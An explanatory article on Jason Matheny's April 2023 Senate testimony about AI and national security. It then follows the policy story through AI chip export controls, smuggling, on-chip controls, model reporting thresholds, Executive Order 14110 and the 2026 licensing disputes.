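# Jason Matheny's April 2023 Senate testimony on artificial intelligence and national security

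## The hearing of 19 April 2023 and what Matheny told it

On 19 April 2023 Jason Matheny, president of the American research organisation RAND, testified about artificial intelligence to the cybersecurity subcommittee of the US Senate Armed Services Committee. He warned that others could steal or misuse advanced AI built in the United States and use it to make cyber and biological weapons. He also listed steps the Department of Defense could take, mainly controlling AI chips, making companies report their largest AI projects, protecting AI models from theft and finding ways to test them before use. Six months later the White House used a law he had named in his testimony to make companies report on large models.

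### Matheny, RAND and the subcommittee

Before the hearing, Matheny had directed the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity, which develops technology for US intelligence agencies. He was also the founding director of the Center for Security and Emerging Technology, a think tank, according to the National Cryptologic Foundation's short biography, *Jason Matheny*. He sat on the National Security Commission on AI, which Congress created through the 2019 defence authorisation act. In the Biden White House he held three posts at once, including coordinator for technology at the National Security Council, according to The Wire China's *Jason Matheny on Tech, National Security and China* (2024). He took over RAND in July 2022.

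RAND is a nonprofit, and the federal government funds much of its work. RAND manages four federally funded research and development centres, which are long-term research bodies that outside organisations run for government agencies. Three serve the Department of Defense and one serves the Department of Homeland Security. FedScoop reported that RAND had a five-year, $494 million contract with Homeland Security for such a centre. Matheny was therefore advising a client, though according to a footnote to his statement, the opinions were his own and not RAND's.

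The subcommittee oversees military cybersecurity and drafts part of the yearly defence authorisation act. Joe Manchin, a West Virginia Democrat, chaired it, and Mike Rounds of South Dakota was the senior Republican. OpenAI had released ChatGPT five months before the hearing. In October 2022 the government had imposed export controls that require sellers to get a licence before sending advanced AI chips to China. In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit, had published an open letter asking for a six-month pause in developing the most powerful AI systems.

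The senators had called the hearing to learn how AI could improve military operations, and the other two witnesses kept to that subject. Shyam Sankar, chief technology officer of the software company Palantir, had visited Ukraine in February and wanted the Pentagon to adopt AI about as fast as Ukraine had. In his *Testimony Before the Senate Armed Services Subcommittee on Cybersecurity* (2023), he urged the department to buy commercial AI, give it to soldiers early and improve it through use. Josh Lospinoso, chief executive of the security company Shift5, argued in *Testimony by Dr. Josh Lospinoso To the Senate Armed Services Committee* that most major weapon systems are not ready for AI, because the military cannot collect the data they generate, and that they are highly vulnerable to cyberattack. Both men were recommending, in part, the kind of thing their companies sell. Only Matheny built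 his opening statement around what could go wrong with the technology itself.

### The written statement

Matheny's written testimony, *Artificial Intelligence* (2023), is less than three pages long and starts with four reasons why AI is awkward for security agencies. Commercial firms drive the technology, often outside any national security framework. It moves faster than government can change its policies or reorganise itself. The people able to assess it mostly work in the private sector and have rarely worked on national security. AI also lacks "conventional intelligence signatures" that would separate benign from malicious use. A missile silo can be recognised from above, but a data centre training a model to design weapons looks much like one training a model to design medicines. Matheny added that China aims to be the world's main centre of AI innovation by 2030, and that both China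 and Russia are pursuing military AI.

The first of four sets of actions is for the Pentagon's own cyber staff. In their strategies and red teams (groups that play the attacker to find weaknesses), they should keep track of AI developments such as the automated development of cyber weapons.

The second set is the longest and needs some vocabulary. Developers make a modern AI model in a training run, a computation that sets the model's parameters, often billions of numbers, from data. The file of learned parameters is the model's weights, and whoever copies that file has the model. The computing power that a training run needs goes by the name of compute. A government that wants to keep a dangerous model away from someone can therefore try to deny them the compute to build it, or guard the weights so that they cannot take it. Matheny proposed measures of both kinds:

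- strong export controls on leading AI chips and on the equipment for making them, with licences for harmless uses of chips that someone could slow down remotely if necessary;
- use of the Defense Production Act, a 1950 law that lets the president direct industry and demand information from it for national defence, to make companies report clusters of more than 1,000 AI chips, training runs of more than 10^27 bit operations and models of more than 100 billion parameters;
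- a clause in Pentagon contracts with cloud-computing firms obliging them to "know your customer", that is, to establish who a client is before letting them train a large model;
- the same screening in contracts with AI developers, together with strong cybersecurity requirements against theft of their models.

He did not define "bit operations", which usually means the number of operations multiplied by the bit length of the numbers involved. Engineers more often count training compute in FLOP, single arithmetic operations on numbers with fractional parts, and the two units give different figures for the same training run.

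The third set concerns intelligence on who is building AI abroad, and with what money, chips, suppliers and people. Matheny wanted new information-sharing arrangements with allies, universities and companies, and short-term government jobs for private-sector experts. The fourth set consists of two ambitious research projects, or "moon shots". One is on-chip controls, features built into AI chips that would stop anyone from developing a large model without security safeguards. The other is a general method for evaluating, through structured tests, how secure and safe an AI system is before anyone deploys it.

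Most of this would have needed no new law. The Pentagon writes its own contracts, the Defense Production Act already existed, and the Commerce Department was already running the chip controls. Matheny did not ask in his written statement for a licensing regime, under which a developer would need government permission to build or release a model.

### What he added when senators asked

Matheny did ask for a licensing regime aloud, within minutes. In the transcript, the Senate Armed Services Committee's *Hearing to Receive Testimony on the State of Artificial Intelligence* (2023), he reads out a shortened version of the statement, without the numerical thresholds. Manchin then asked what Congress could learn from the internet. He dated the internet to 1983 and noted that Section 230, the law on websites' liability for what users post, came only in 1996. Matheny replied that large models could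 help people develop very capable cyber and biological weapons and run disinformation campaigns at scale. "I think we need a licensing regime," he said. It would cover the models, the compute behind them, and trained models that companies were "open sourcing", which usually means publishing the weights for anyone to download (such models are now called open-weight). He thought developers should not be free to share models above a certain size and capability around the world, and should have to give security guarantees before deploying them.

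Matheny did not mention biological weapons or disinformation in his written testimony, and cyber weapons were the only weapons he named there. He also did not propose limits on open release in the written testimony, but proposed that companies report the distribution of large models. When Eric Schmitt, a Missouri Republican, asked about regulation later in the hearing, Matheny spoke of requiring reports under the Defense Production Act and, in the same sentence, of "preventing open sourcing of models that could be used by adversaries maliciously". Preventing open release is a much bigger step than requiring reports, and he did not explain whether the 1950 act would allow it.

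Matheny came back to licensing in the last answer of the morning. Rounds, a pilot, had asked whether AI, unlike an autopilot, would also decide where to go. Matheny said current systems were "co-pilots in training" and that the country needed a licensing regime so that those systems would earn a pilot's licence at the end.

His earlier testimony that year suggests that the April text was narrower because of its audience, not because he doubted the biological threat. Matheny's *RAND President and CEO Presenting to House Permanent Select Committee on Intelligence* (2023), presented on 28 February, treated synthetic biology and AI as two separate dangers. Synthetic biology could let a state, a group or one person construct viruses able to kill many millions, and AI could produce new cyber weapons and disinformation. Eight days later he linked the two. Matheny's *Challenges to U.S. National Security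 and Competitiveness Posed by AI* (2023), written for the Senate's homeland security committee, lists the design of advanced biological weapons among the uses of AI and asks for more spending on biodefence because AI might design pathogens far more destructive than natural ones. It also suggests that the government *consider* a regulatory framework and *consider* tracking where high-performance computing hardware goes. In April he added numbers and a legal basis to the tracking proposal and, at least in speech, said "need" where he had earlier said "consider".

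### Theft, and the argument over a pause

Schmitt asked all three witnesses what kept them up at night. Lospinoso named the Chinese government's hoard of data, and Sankar wondered whether the United States had the will to adopt AI fast enough. Matheny's answer was "AI being applied to the development of new cyber weapons and bioweapons" against which there are no reliable defences. He said an AI model used this way would most likely have been stolen from the United States or built with American technology, chips or chipmaking equipment.

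Most of Matheny's programme depends on this claim about causes. Better security at American laboratories makes it less likely that a dangerous model is stolen, and export controls make it less likely that an adversary builds one on American chips. Washington can do both without China's agreement. Matheny offered no figures for how likely each route was, and he limited the claim to "right now". The claim also leaves out a simpler route, in which an American company publishes the model's weights, although he had covered that in his answer to Manchin.

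Lospinoso said that once researchers have described an algorithm in papers and doctoral theses, it can no longer be kept secret, so guarding models does little more than delay adversaries. He preferred to guard the data, which adversaries cannot get from a published paper. His argument has some force against keeping methods secret but less against protecting weights, because someone who has read the paper still needs the compute to train the model, while someone who steals the weights does not. Matheny, in any case, said he expected the chip controls to cause delay.

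Rounds thought the greater risk was to pause, as the open letter proposed, while rivals leapt ahead, and he asked whether anyone could expect other countries to stop. Matheny thought it "close to impossible" to broker a verifiable international pause and was unsure that democracies would use the time well. He wanted democracies to keep their lead and set the first guardrails, which he believed would also win over allies. Sankar asked what would be different "in five months and 29 days", apart from having handed the advantage to an adversary. Lospinoso called a pause unworkable and said the United States would lose its say over ethics and norms if it paused.

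Only in his answer to Schmitt, Matheny said the strongest argument for a pause was that American laboratories needed to fix their cybersecurity so that adversaries would be less likely to steal their models. This is consistent with the rest of his position, because verification is a problem for a treaty, and a laboratory can pause to secure its own systems without one. If its weights can leak, moving faster also speeds up whoever is taking them. He did not recommend a pause even on those terms, and the transcript breaks off at that point because of technical problems.

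RAND later made a short highlights video of Matheny's testimony, also titled *Artificial Intelligence* (2023). It includes the argument for a pause but omits the phrase "close to impossible" and the licensing regime.

Much of the video comes from his reply to Gary Peters, a Michigan Democrat, who asked about investment priorities. Matheny said private money was already pouring into AI, so the government should do what only it can do, and he put immigration first. China, he said, has about four and a half times the US population, produces more PhDs and has twice as many master's students in science and engineering. The United States can attract scientists from everywhere but often does not let them stay. Rounds agreed and brought up Albert Einstein. In the same reply, Matheny proposed research into breaking other countries' models, for instance by data poisoning, which means corrupting the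 data a model learns from. The written statement contains no such proposal.

### The reception and the defence act

The senators were friendly. Manchin feared fakes, such as a false declaration of war. Schmitt doubted Matheny's hope of having the upside of AI without the downside, and said there would be no pause. Of the other two witnesses, Sankar said he would welcome regulation, with heavy testing, and Lospinoso thought it necessary because technical controls on misuse are so hard to build. The trade publication MeriTalk reported a bipartisan consensus that the United States should move first on guardrails, but noted that only four of the subcommittee's nine members came to ask questions.

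News reports of the hearing emphasized different things. FCW's *AI/ML advancements outpacing federal policies, cyber experts warn* (2023) led with Matheny's warning and his call for licensing. It presented the pause letter as the opposite view, which is odd, since the letter also asked for independently audited safety rules. Defense Daily's *SASC Cybersecurity Panel Witnesses Push Back Against Suggestion of Pause* focused on all three witnesses' rejection of a pause. In the South China Morning Post, Delaney's *For US to keep military edge over China and Russia, data reforms* opened with the Pentagon's trouble owning its data and quoted Sankar first.

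Manchin had also asked the witnesses to put a small team together and send the subcommittee their ideas for legislation within 30 to 60 days. If they did, neither they nor the subcommittee appears to have published those ideas.

The obvious place for such ideas was the defence authorisation act for fiscal 2024, which the full Senate Armed Services Committee approved on 22 June 2023, two months after the hearing. The cybersecurity section of the committee's *National Defense Authorization Act Fiscal Year 2024 Executive Summary* (2023) includes a plan to modernise the Pentagon's cyber red teams and a prize for technology that detects or watermarks AI-generated content, but does not mention the hearing. The act became law in December. Its AI provisions, reproduced by the policy archive AGORA in *FY2024 NDAA, Title XV, Subtitle E ("Artificial Intelligence")* (2023), require the Secretary of Defense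 to plan for the security of AI models and for defence against hostile AI. These provisions are close to Matheny's first set of actions, but they include no duty on companies to report large training runs, no customer screening and no licensing.

Sankar got something closer to what he had asked for. He had complained that nobody could run the best language models on secret networks, and section 1544 requires a plan to make commercial models available on them. This is still weak evidence of the hearing's influence, because both the House and Senate bills contained versions of the section, according to the law firm Akin Gump's *Lawmakers Advance Artificial Intelligence Provisions in Must-Pass Defense Bill*. The section's text also doesn't credit any witness.

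## Keeping advanced AI chips from adversaries

Matheny put chips first among his measures for keeping advanced AI from "bad actors". He proposed export controls, with licences for harmless uses of chips that could be slowed down remotely, and research into on-chip controls as a long-term bet. He said of the export controls only that the first steps could "at least delay" China's access to very high-performance computing, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript.

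He also told the senators that AI depends on data, algorithms and compute, and on the talent behind them. In *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence*, Sastry, Heim and colleagues (2024) explain why compute is the easiest of these for a government to withhold. Anyone can copy data, algorithms and trained models, but chips are physical goods that a seller can refuse to supply. Large training runs are hard to hide because they often take thousands of chips in a data centre that uses a lot of power. Officials can count chips and measure their speed. Only a few companies can make advanced chips. Nvidia designs the leading ones, TSMC manufactures them in Taiwan, and ASML of the Netherlands is the only supplier of the extreme ultraviolet (EUV) lithography machines that print the finest circuits.

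Sastry and colleagues also warn that a small specialised model can be dangerous without much compute, and that progress in algorithms and hardware can weaken controls over time. Chip controls therefore address some of Matheny's fears better than others. They can slow a state that wants to train the largest models, but they do little to stop a small group from adapting a published model to help design a pathogen.

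### What the controls cover and what they let through

The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), the Commerce Department office that runs export controls, issued the first rules in October 2022. They required a licence to send China any chip that exceeded limits on both how fast it calculates and how fast it exchanges data with other chips. The second limit mattered because a large training run splits the work among thousands of chips, which must constantly exchange results. The rules also covered equipment for making advanced chips, as well as chips made abroad with American technology, which brought in Nvidia's chips because they are made in Taiwan. Nvidia then designed versions for Chinese customers that exchanged data more slowly, and in October 2023 BIS dropped the data-exchange limit and tightened the limits on processing power.

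To get a licence, a seller tells BIS what it wants to ship, to whom and for what use. Other departments, including Defense, can object, and BIS may approve, refuse or attach conditions. How strict the controls are therefore depends a lot on the people who run them. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, pressed staff to speed up approvals of Nvidia's powerful H200 chip for China, according to three people with knowledge of the matter cited in The Information's *U.S. Commerce Department Rushed to Clear Nvidia H200 Exports to China*. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Nvidia H200 sales to China were fast-tracked by a top US official* that he sometimes did so over other agencies' objections.

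The Biden administration's last big change was the AI Diffusion Rule of January 2025, which would have sorted countries into tiers under a worldwide licensing system for advanced chips. After protests from industry and allies, the Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would not enforce the rule. The administration formally withdrew most of the rule only in November 2026, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026).

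The Trump administration also went back and forth on sales to China itself. In April 2025 it halted exports of the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed to fit under the limits, and three months later it let them resume, according to Becher's *Trump Lifted the AI Chip Ban on China*. In December it agreed to sales of the stronger H200, but not of Blackwell, Nvidia's most advanced line at the time. Since January 2026 BIS has considered H200 applications one by one. Reuters' *Nvidia stops shipping US-approved AI chips to China* (2026) reports that the chips must pass through the United States on their way from Taiwan so that the government can collect a 25% tariff.

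Few licensed chips reached China at first. EconoTimes' *U.S. Records Show Approvals for More Than 879,000 AI Chips for China* (2026) describes House committee records of licences for Nvidia and AMD chips from December 2025 to May 2026, with the note "Approved, not shipped". In July, *US licenses widen Nvidia H200 access in China, but shipments remain minimal* (Li, 2026) found that deliveries were still negligible. Nvidia then sold $2.4 billion of licensed chips to China in the quarter that ended on 25 October. In November its interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said Nvidia had stopped shipping them but gave no reason.

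Reuters reported that by then Beijing was restricting imports to reduce its dependence on American technology, and that about 600,000 H200s were in Hong Kong. American export rules treat Hong Kong as part of China, so those chips had already cleared the American controls, and only the Chinese government was keeping them off the mainland.

### Smuggling, subsidiaries and rented computing

Chinese companies have also obtained chips without a licence. *AI and the American Dream* (Feith, 2026), written testimony to the Senate banking committee in favour of stricter controls, cites an estimate that between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100-equivalents were smuggled to China by the end of 2025. The H100 was Nvidia's leading chip of 2022. The median estimate, about 660,000, would be roughly a third of China's total AI compute. In March 2026 federal prosecutors charged a co-founder of the server maker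 Super Micro over an alleged $2.5 billion scheme to move servers with restricted chips to China through Malaysia.

Buying through a subsidiary abroad was simpler. The 2022 controls had covered Chinese companies wherever they were. The Diffusion Rule absorbed that restriction in January 2025, and the restriction seems to have lapsed when the Trump administration stopped enforcing the rule. Chinese firms still could not buy Blackwell chips at home, but according to Feith, their subsidiaries in Malaysia or Singapore could buy servers full of them. BIS stated on 31 May 2026 that such sales need a licence. After Beijing threatened to retaliate, the administration had also shelved a rule that would have extended restrictions on blacklisted companies to any firm they own at least half of.

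Chinese developers can train models on advanced chips without importing them, by renting computing power from data centres in places such as Malaysia or Virginia. ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026) describes Megaspeed, a Singapore company that supplies Chinese firms with computing power from data centres in Southeast Asia. American and Singaporean authorities have investigated whether it also diverted Nvidia chips to China.

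Days later BIS issued a rule on renting. BIS (2026) says the rule is meant to stop anyone getting round the existing restrictions through data centres in third countries. Since 19 November, according to Morrison Foerster, exporters have needed a licence for advanced chips if they know that a data centre will use them to supply more than 12 million units of "total processing performance" to companies from China or other countries under a US arms embargo. Total processing performance is a chip's speed, in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the bit length of the numbers it processes, much like the "bit operations" in Matheny's threshold for training runs. Twelve million units is about 760 H100s, fewer than the 1,000 chips at which he wanted companies to report a cluster.

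The rule adds linked sites together, so splitting the work among them does not help. Data centres that already serve such customers above the limit have 90 days to get a licence. Advanced chips for Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil now also need a licence, with an exception for qualifying American companies. BIS is taking comments until 19 January 2027 and could still change the rule.

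Because the rule depends on what the exporter knows, a customer that hides its Chinese parent company may still be able to buy chips. Enforcement therefore needs much more intelligence on foreign AI companies and their supply chains, which is the third of Matheny's four sets of actions. He presented it as a way to follow adversaries' progress, but an export officer needs the same information to tell a real Malaysian cloud company from a front. The White House's AI Action Plan of July 2025 similarly proposed a joint effort by the Commerce Department and intelligence officials to enforce the chip controls worldwide. Eleven months later, Feith was still asking Congress to check whether BIS had enough staff, technical expertise and intelligence support. He also noted that BIS was on course to add fewer names to its blacklist, the Entity List, than in any year for a decade.

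Better intelligence would not help much if officials were reluctant to act on it. The Commerce Department began investigating Megaspeed in 2024, but in November 2026 the Treasury Secretary, Scott Bessent, said the department had been late to restrict Nvidia's exports to the company. ABC News reported that Trump had suggested the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, may have held back to avoid a "blow up" with China.

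### Controls inside the chip

Once a chip is abroad, export controls give the government little power over it. Throttling, which limits the chip's speed, would restore some of that power. A chip can contain a secure module with a secret key that is very hard to read from outside. The regulator issues a digitally signed licence with an expiry date, and the chip's built-in software allows full speed only while the licence is valid. If the regulator learns that an unauthorised user has the chip, it does not renew the licence.

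Knight (2024) reports in *Etching AI Controls Into Silicon Could Keep Doomsday at Bay* that the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, has proposed a scheme with renewable licences. One of the scheme's designers suggested that the chip could also allow a model to be used only after it had passed a safety test. Nvidia's training chips already contain secure modules. In November 2023, researchers at the Future of Life Institute and the start-up Mithril Security used the secure module in an Intel processor to show how to block unauthorised use of an AI model.

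A location check uses the same kind of key and relies on the limit set by the speed of light. A server at a known address sends the chip a random number, the chip signs and returns it, and the server times the exchange. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres per millisecond, so a round trip of 10 milliseconds or less means the chip is at most 1,000 kilometres away. A smuggler can make a chip seem farther away by delaying its reply, but cannot make it seem nearer. So a chip in Shenzhen, about 2,600 kilometres from Singapore, cannot pass for one in Singapore.

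Both schemes fail if someone extracts a chip's key, because a cheap device in Singapore could then respond in place of a chip in Shenzhen. A smuggler who has the chip can keep trying to extract the key indefinitely. Thieves might also steal the regulator's signing key or find a flaw that lets them switch off the check. The system would not cover chips sold without these features. A location check also would not stop adversaries from renting a chip remotely, since the chip stays where its owner declared it.

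Matheny's "moon shot", a chip that blocks the training of large models without safeguards, is even harder. A single chip performs arithmetic without any record of its purpose, so stopping a large training run would require counting the arithmetic done across many chips or limiting how many can work together. Sastry and colleagues list physical limits on networking between chips as one option, but say some ideas for governing compute still need fundamental research.

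Nvidia objects that a remote off switch is a security risk, since a hostile government that gained control of it could shut down American data centres. In August 2025, soon after China's internet regulator questioned the company about possible backdoors in the H20, Nvidia's chief security officer, David Reber, wrote that its chips had no kill switches and should not have any. Foreign customers may also hesitate to buy chips that the US government can disable. These are good arguments against a switch that works on command, but weaker ones against a location check, which only reports where the chip is. They apply partly to an expiring licence, which needs no permanent connection to the chip but would still let a government cut off a customer by declining to renew it.

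Congress has been considering the milder kind of control. According to Feith, the Chip Security Act would require makers of advanced chips to build in technical measures that detect and prevent diversion. ABC News reported that chip tracking was still a proposal in the Senate in mid-November 2026, as were bills to let Congress review chip licences for China and to make allies match American controls on chipmaking equipment. A bill to extend export controls to remote access had passed the House. Any of these bills that Congress does not pass before its term ends in early January 2027 will lapse.

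### How much the controls have delayed China

According to figures Feith cites, Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as the best from Huawei, its main Chinese rival, and the gap could reach 17 times by 2027. Huawei's Ascend 950PR, on sale since about March 2026, still trails Nvidia's H100, from 2022. The gap in output is even larger. The Institute for Progress, a think tank, estimates that in 2026 the United States will produce the equivalent of about 6.89 million of Nvidia's B300 chips, and Huawei between 62,000 and 160,000, or roughly 1–2% as much.

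Feith is an advocate and some of these numbers are forecasts, but leaders at Alibaba, Tencent and DeepSeek have also said publicly that a shortage of advanced chips holds them back. Not all of the gap comes from the controls Matheny praised. Feith's clearest example of an effective control is the one on EUV machines, which the United States has coordinated with the Netherlands since 2019.

The gap in models is much smaller. The best open-weight models in December 2026 are Chinese, and they trail the leading American models by some months. China may need fewer chips than Washington assumed, or it may have been using American ones. According to Technopolis News' *Nvidia halts H200 chip sales to China after Huang's exit* (2026), every leading Chinese model shows signs of training on banned Blackwell chips, possibly in data centres outside China. This is weak evidence because the article does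 not specify the signs, but the smuggling estimates support the same conclusion.

Licensed sales could also have narrowed the chip gap. If smuggled chips made up a third of China's compute, the total at the end of 2025 was about two million H100-equivalents. If all 879,000 licensed chips had arrived and had been as fast as the H200, which roughly matches the H100's speed, they would have added more than 40% to that total.

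Matheny spoke of delaying China's access to high-performance computing. Export controls have probably done this, though less well than the figures for Huawei alone suggest. The lag of some months in Chinese models is less reassuring, given his fear that AI could help someone design a weapon. If a Chinese open-weight model became good enough to do that, anyone could download it, and export controls on training chips would come too late.

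The controls also reduce American companies' sales. The investment bank Jefferies forecasts that the November rule could reduce Nvidia's data-centre revenue by $44 billion to $62 billion next year, according to Technopolis News. Huang had argued for years that giving up the Chinese market was a disservice to the United States. Kress expects demand for newer chips to protect Nvidia's overall revenue. Feith thinks market share in China is the wrong measure, because the chips would help Chinese companies train better models and sell AI infrastructure to other countries.

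Critics also say that the controls push China to build its own chip industry. Feith replies that China came to dominate solar panels, batteries and drones without comparable American controls, and that its drive for self-reliance is older than the chip rules. Beijing would therefore probably have wanted its own chips anyway, but the controls may still have made China try harder or brought Huawei more customers. The H200 episode partly supports Feith. Beijing held back most of the H200 chips that Washington was willing to sell, so loosening the controls may not restore China's dependence on American chips.

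China's progress will depend heavily on chipmaking equipment, which Feith thinks may be the most important export-control issue. China still buys enormous volumes of it from Japanese and Dutch suppliers and from American firms that export from sites abroad.

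## Reporting and licensing large AI models, and the dispute over RAND's influence

Export controls can keep chips out of other countries, but the US government learns little from them about what companies are building at home. Matheny proposed tracking models from the data centre to release through reporting under the Defense Production Act, customer screening and, in his spoken answers, licensing.

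These checks give the government very different amounts of power. Through reporting, officials learn that a model exists but can't stop it. Screening can stop a suspicious customer, but the company makes that decision, so the government has a veto only under licensing.

Matheny wanted the Pentagon to require cloud companies with defence contracts to screen all their customers, and he told Schmitt that federal contracts already carried a similar rule for other purposes, according to the Senate Armed Services Committee's transcript. The Pentagon could have added this requirement to its contracts quickly. But the requirement would not bind cloud companies without defence contracts, and a customer with something to hide could rent from one of them.

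### What the three thresholds would catch

Matheny's example thresholds were more than 1,000 AI chips in a cluster, 10^27 bit operations in a training run and 100 billion parameters in a model. (The online text prints the second figure as "1027", without the superscript.) The three thresholds would apply to quite different projects.

Comparing them means converting bit operations into FLOP. On the usual reading of Matheny's undefined unit, which is an interpretation, one divides by the bit length:

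- at 16 bits, 10^27 ÷ 16 = 6.25 × 10^25 FLOP;
- at 8 bits, 10^27 ÷ 8 = 1.25 × 10^26 FLOP.

If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful FLOP per second, about 40% of the H100's peak 16-bit speed, a cluster of 1,000 chips does 4 × 10^17 per second and needs about five years to reach the 16-bit figure. Finishing in three months would take about 20,000 chips. Many companies would therefore have had to report a cluster without ever doing a training run large enough to report.

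The threshold of 100 billion parameters corresponds to even less compute. OpenAI's GPT-3, released in 2020, exceeds it with 175 billion parameters, but its training took only about 3 × 10^23 FLOP, roughly one two-hundredth of the 16-bit figure. A developer can also stay under the threshold and use the compute to train on more data instead, so the number of parameters is a poor guide to what a model can do.

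This mismatch does little harm in reporting. A low chip threshold lets officials see who could soon train a large model, and filling in a form takes little effort. The mismatch would matter much more if the same thresholds were used for licensing, because a 1,000-chip threshold would cover many projects that pose no unusual danger.

In *Advancing Trustworthy Artificial Intelligence* (2023), his testimony to the House science committee on 22 June, Matheny kept the chip and parameter thresholds from the Senate hearing but changed the one for training runs to 10^26 "operations". This is 60% higher than the April figure for a 16-bit run and 20% lower for an 8-bit run. The new threshold is also simpler to apply because it does not depend on the precision of the numbers used. The April threshold counted bit operations, so a developer could do twice as many calculations before reporting by moving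 from 16-bit to 8-bit numbers.

In his June testimony, Matheny also left out the Defense Production Act and extended his proposal for customer screening from defence contracts to all federal contracts. He now wanted developers to assess risks before training models and to test the models before deployment. He still did not ask in writing for licences.

### The 2023 executive order and its repeal

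Executive Order 14110, which President Biden signed on 30 October 2023, set its main reporting threshold at 10^26 operations, with a lower one of 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequence data, such as DNA. The lower threshold partly addresses the objection that a small specialised model can be dangerous. The order also covered clusters with a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second, which would take between 50,000 and 100,000 H100s, depending on the bit length. Far larger clusters could therefore go unreported than under Matheny's proposal.

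Companies developing such models had to tell the Commerce Department about the models' training and its security, who held the weights and how they protected them, and what red teams had found. The legal basis was probably section 705 of the Defense Production Act, according to the Institute for Law & AI's *Existing Authorities for Oversight of Frontier AI Models*. That section lets the president obtain information "by regulation, subpoena, or otherwise" for national defence. The department had begun to require reports by 29 January 2024.

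This use of the section was unusual because the order required continuous reporting in peacetime. The department had mostly used the section for one-off surveys of defence-related industries, and had last surveyed the AI industry in 1994. When Congress renewed the act in 1992, President George H. W. Bush objected that even peacetime surveys under section 705 would "intrude inappropriately into the lives of Americans" who own and work in businesses. Critics of Biden's order argued that the act was about production, not restriction, and that AI was not a national emergency. The Institute for Law & AI found those arguments legally dubious but thought the order raised real questions about executive overreach. The argument about production seems weak against a duty to report, which restricts nothing, but it would be much stronger against a licensing requirement.

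The Commerce Department proposed two permanent rules. The first, in January 2024, would have required American cloud providers to verify the identity of foreign customers and report when one of them trained a large model that could help with cyberattacks. It went further than Matheny's contract clause by covering providers without government contracts, but it left out American customers. The second, in September 2024, would have required quarterly reports from developers above the 10^26 threshold and from owners of very large clusters. The department had finalised neither when Donald Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025, his first day back in office.

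Fortune (2025) reported that the new administration said Biden's order had imposed "unnecessarily burdensome requirements" that would stifle innovation and threaten American leadership. This is hard to accept for the reporting duty alone, which applied to a handful of companies already spending enormous sums on training and did not delay any release. The complaint makes more sense as a fear of what the reports might lead to.

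A later president who reissued the order could have relied on it only while section 705 of the Defense Production Act remained in force. Congress had last renewed the Act in 2019, for six years, so section 705 would lapse in September 2025 without another renewal. The law Matheny had chosen needed no new vote in 2023, but a lasting reporting system would have needed one.

### Licensing returns in 2026

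According to Fortune (2026), by May 2026 the administration was considering an executive order that would revive much of Biden's approach, although it had criticised his safety efforts and "licensing regimes". Rumman Chowdhury, an AI auditor who had testified beside Matheny in June 2023, called the change "a 180" in another Fortune article (2026). That article linked the change to alarm over Anthropic's Mythos model and worries about cyberwarfare and infrastructure. Matheny had made his case to the Senate on similar grounds.

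The technology industry pushed back. Kahn (2026), in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order*, reported that Trump's former AI adviser David Sacks and Meta's chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, played key roles in persuading the president not to sign an AI executive order. The order issued in June called for a voluntary framework that would give the government access to leading models up to 30 days before release, and it disclaimed any licensing requirement, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026).

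On 12 June the Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which the company restored on 1 July. Axios' *Inside the White House's AI power center* (2026) reported that the Commerce Secretary, Howard Lutnick, had signed the letter that started the confrontation. It described the result as effectively a licensing regime that could extend to other companies, and Lawfare drew the same conclusion. After Anthropic's withdrawal, OpenAI limited the first release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request.

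Export law makes such a step easy. The Institute for Law & AI explains that the law treats software and data as items that can need a licence, and counts showing a controlled item to a foreigner inside the United States as an export. Officials can also notify a single company by letter that a particular action needs a licence, without first publishing a general rule.

The outcome resembles what Matheny asked for in April 2023, but he proposed a general rule for tools "above a certain size with a certain level of capability", so a company could have known in advance whether it needed permission. The Commerce Department's action in June targeted a single company. When officials decide case by case, other companies cannot easily tell what would bring the same treatment, and outsiders cannot easily tell whether officials treat competitors equally.

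The other difference concerns open-weight models. Export rules generally do not cover software that its owner has published without restrictions, so the government can most easily apply them to companies that keep their weights private. The rules are harder to use against the open release that Matheny most wanted to prevent.

### The arguments over licences and open models

Matheny had also suggested using the Defense Production Act to prevent open release, but it is poorly suited to that. Section 705 only lets the government collect information. Another part of the act lets the president allocate materials and services for national defence, and in theory he could direct scarce chips only to developers that met licensing conditions. But no president has used the allocation power since the Cold War, and withholding chips would not stop a developer from releasing a model it had already trained.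 The Institute for Law & AI concluded that a full system of tracking and licensing would almost certainly need new legislation.

Many critics worry about competition. At Matheny's June 2023 hearing, the venture capitalist Shahin Farshchi said the most advanced generative models cost more than $100 million to train. He feared that power would concentrate in a few companies, as it had with Standard Oil. Farshchi wanted wider access to computing and was not attacking licences, but a licence would add another cost, which large companies with legal departments could bear most easily. A high threshold would exempt start-ups at first, because a company that cannot spend $100 million will not get near 10^26 operations. Fewer would be exempt as chips became cheaper, unless officials kept raising the threshold.

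Matheny thought regulation could help the industry. He wrote in his House testimony that government standards and testing had made American aircraft and medicines safer, and that customers trusted them as a result. He thought a serious AI accident could end the United States' lead, much as nuclear accidents had set back nuclear power. He added that many AI companies were asking for oversight because it was "good for business". Critics could cite those requests as evidence that the big companies expected to gain from the rules.

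The comparison with aircraft is also imperfect, because an aviation regulator can test a wing against known ways in which wings fail. Matheny listed a general method for evaluating AI systems among his "moon shots", so he was asking for licensing before the tests it would rely on had been designed. A regulator without good tests would have to approve models on weak evidence or hold back safe ones. Reporting doesn't depend on such tests, which is a good reason to start with it.

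Clément Delangue, chief executive of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, argued for openness at the same hearing. He said published research and software had produced most of the recent progress in AI, and open models let universities, charities and officials examine the technology without relying on large companies. Users had shared more than 200,000 open models on his platform. Matheny's limits would not have affected most of these, because, as Delangue said, they were usually smaller and specialised, but would have affected the few open models strong enough to compete with the big companies' own.

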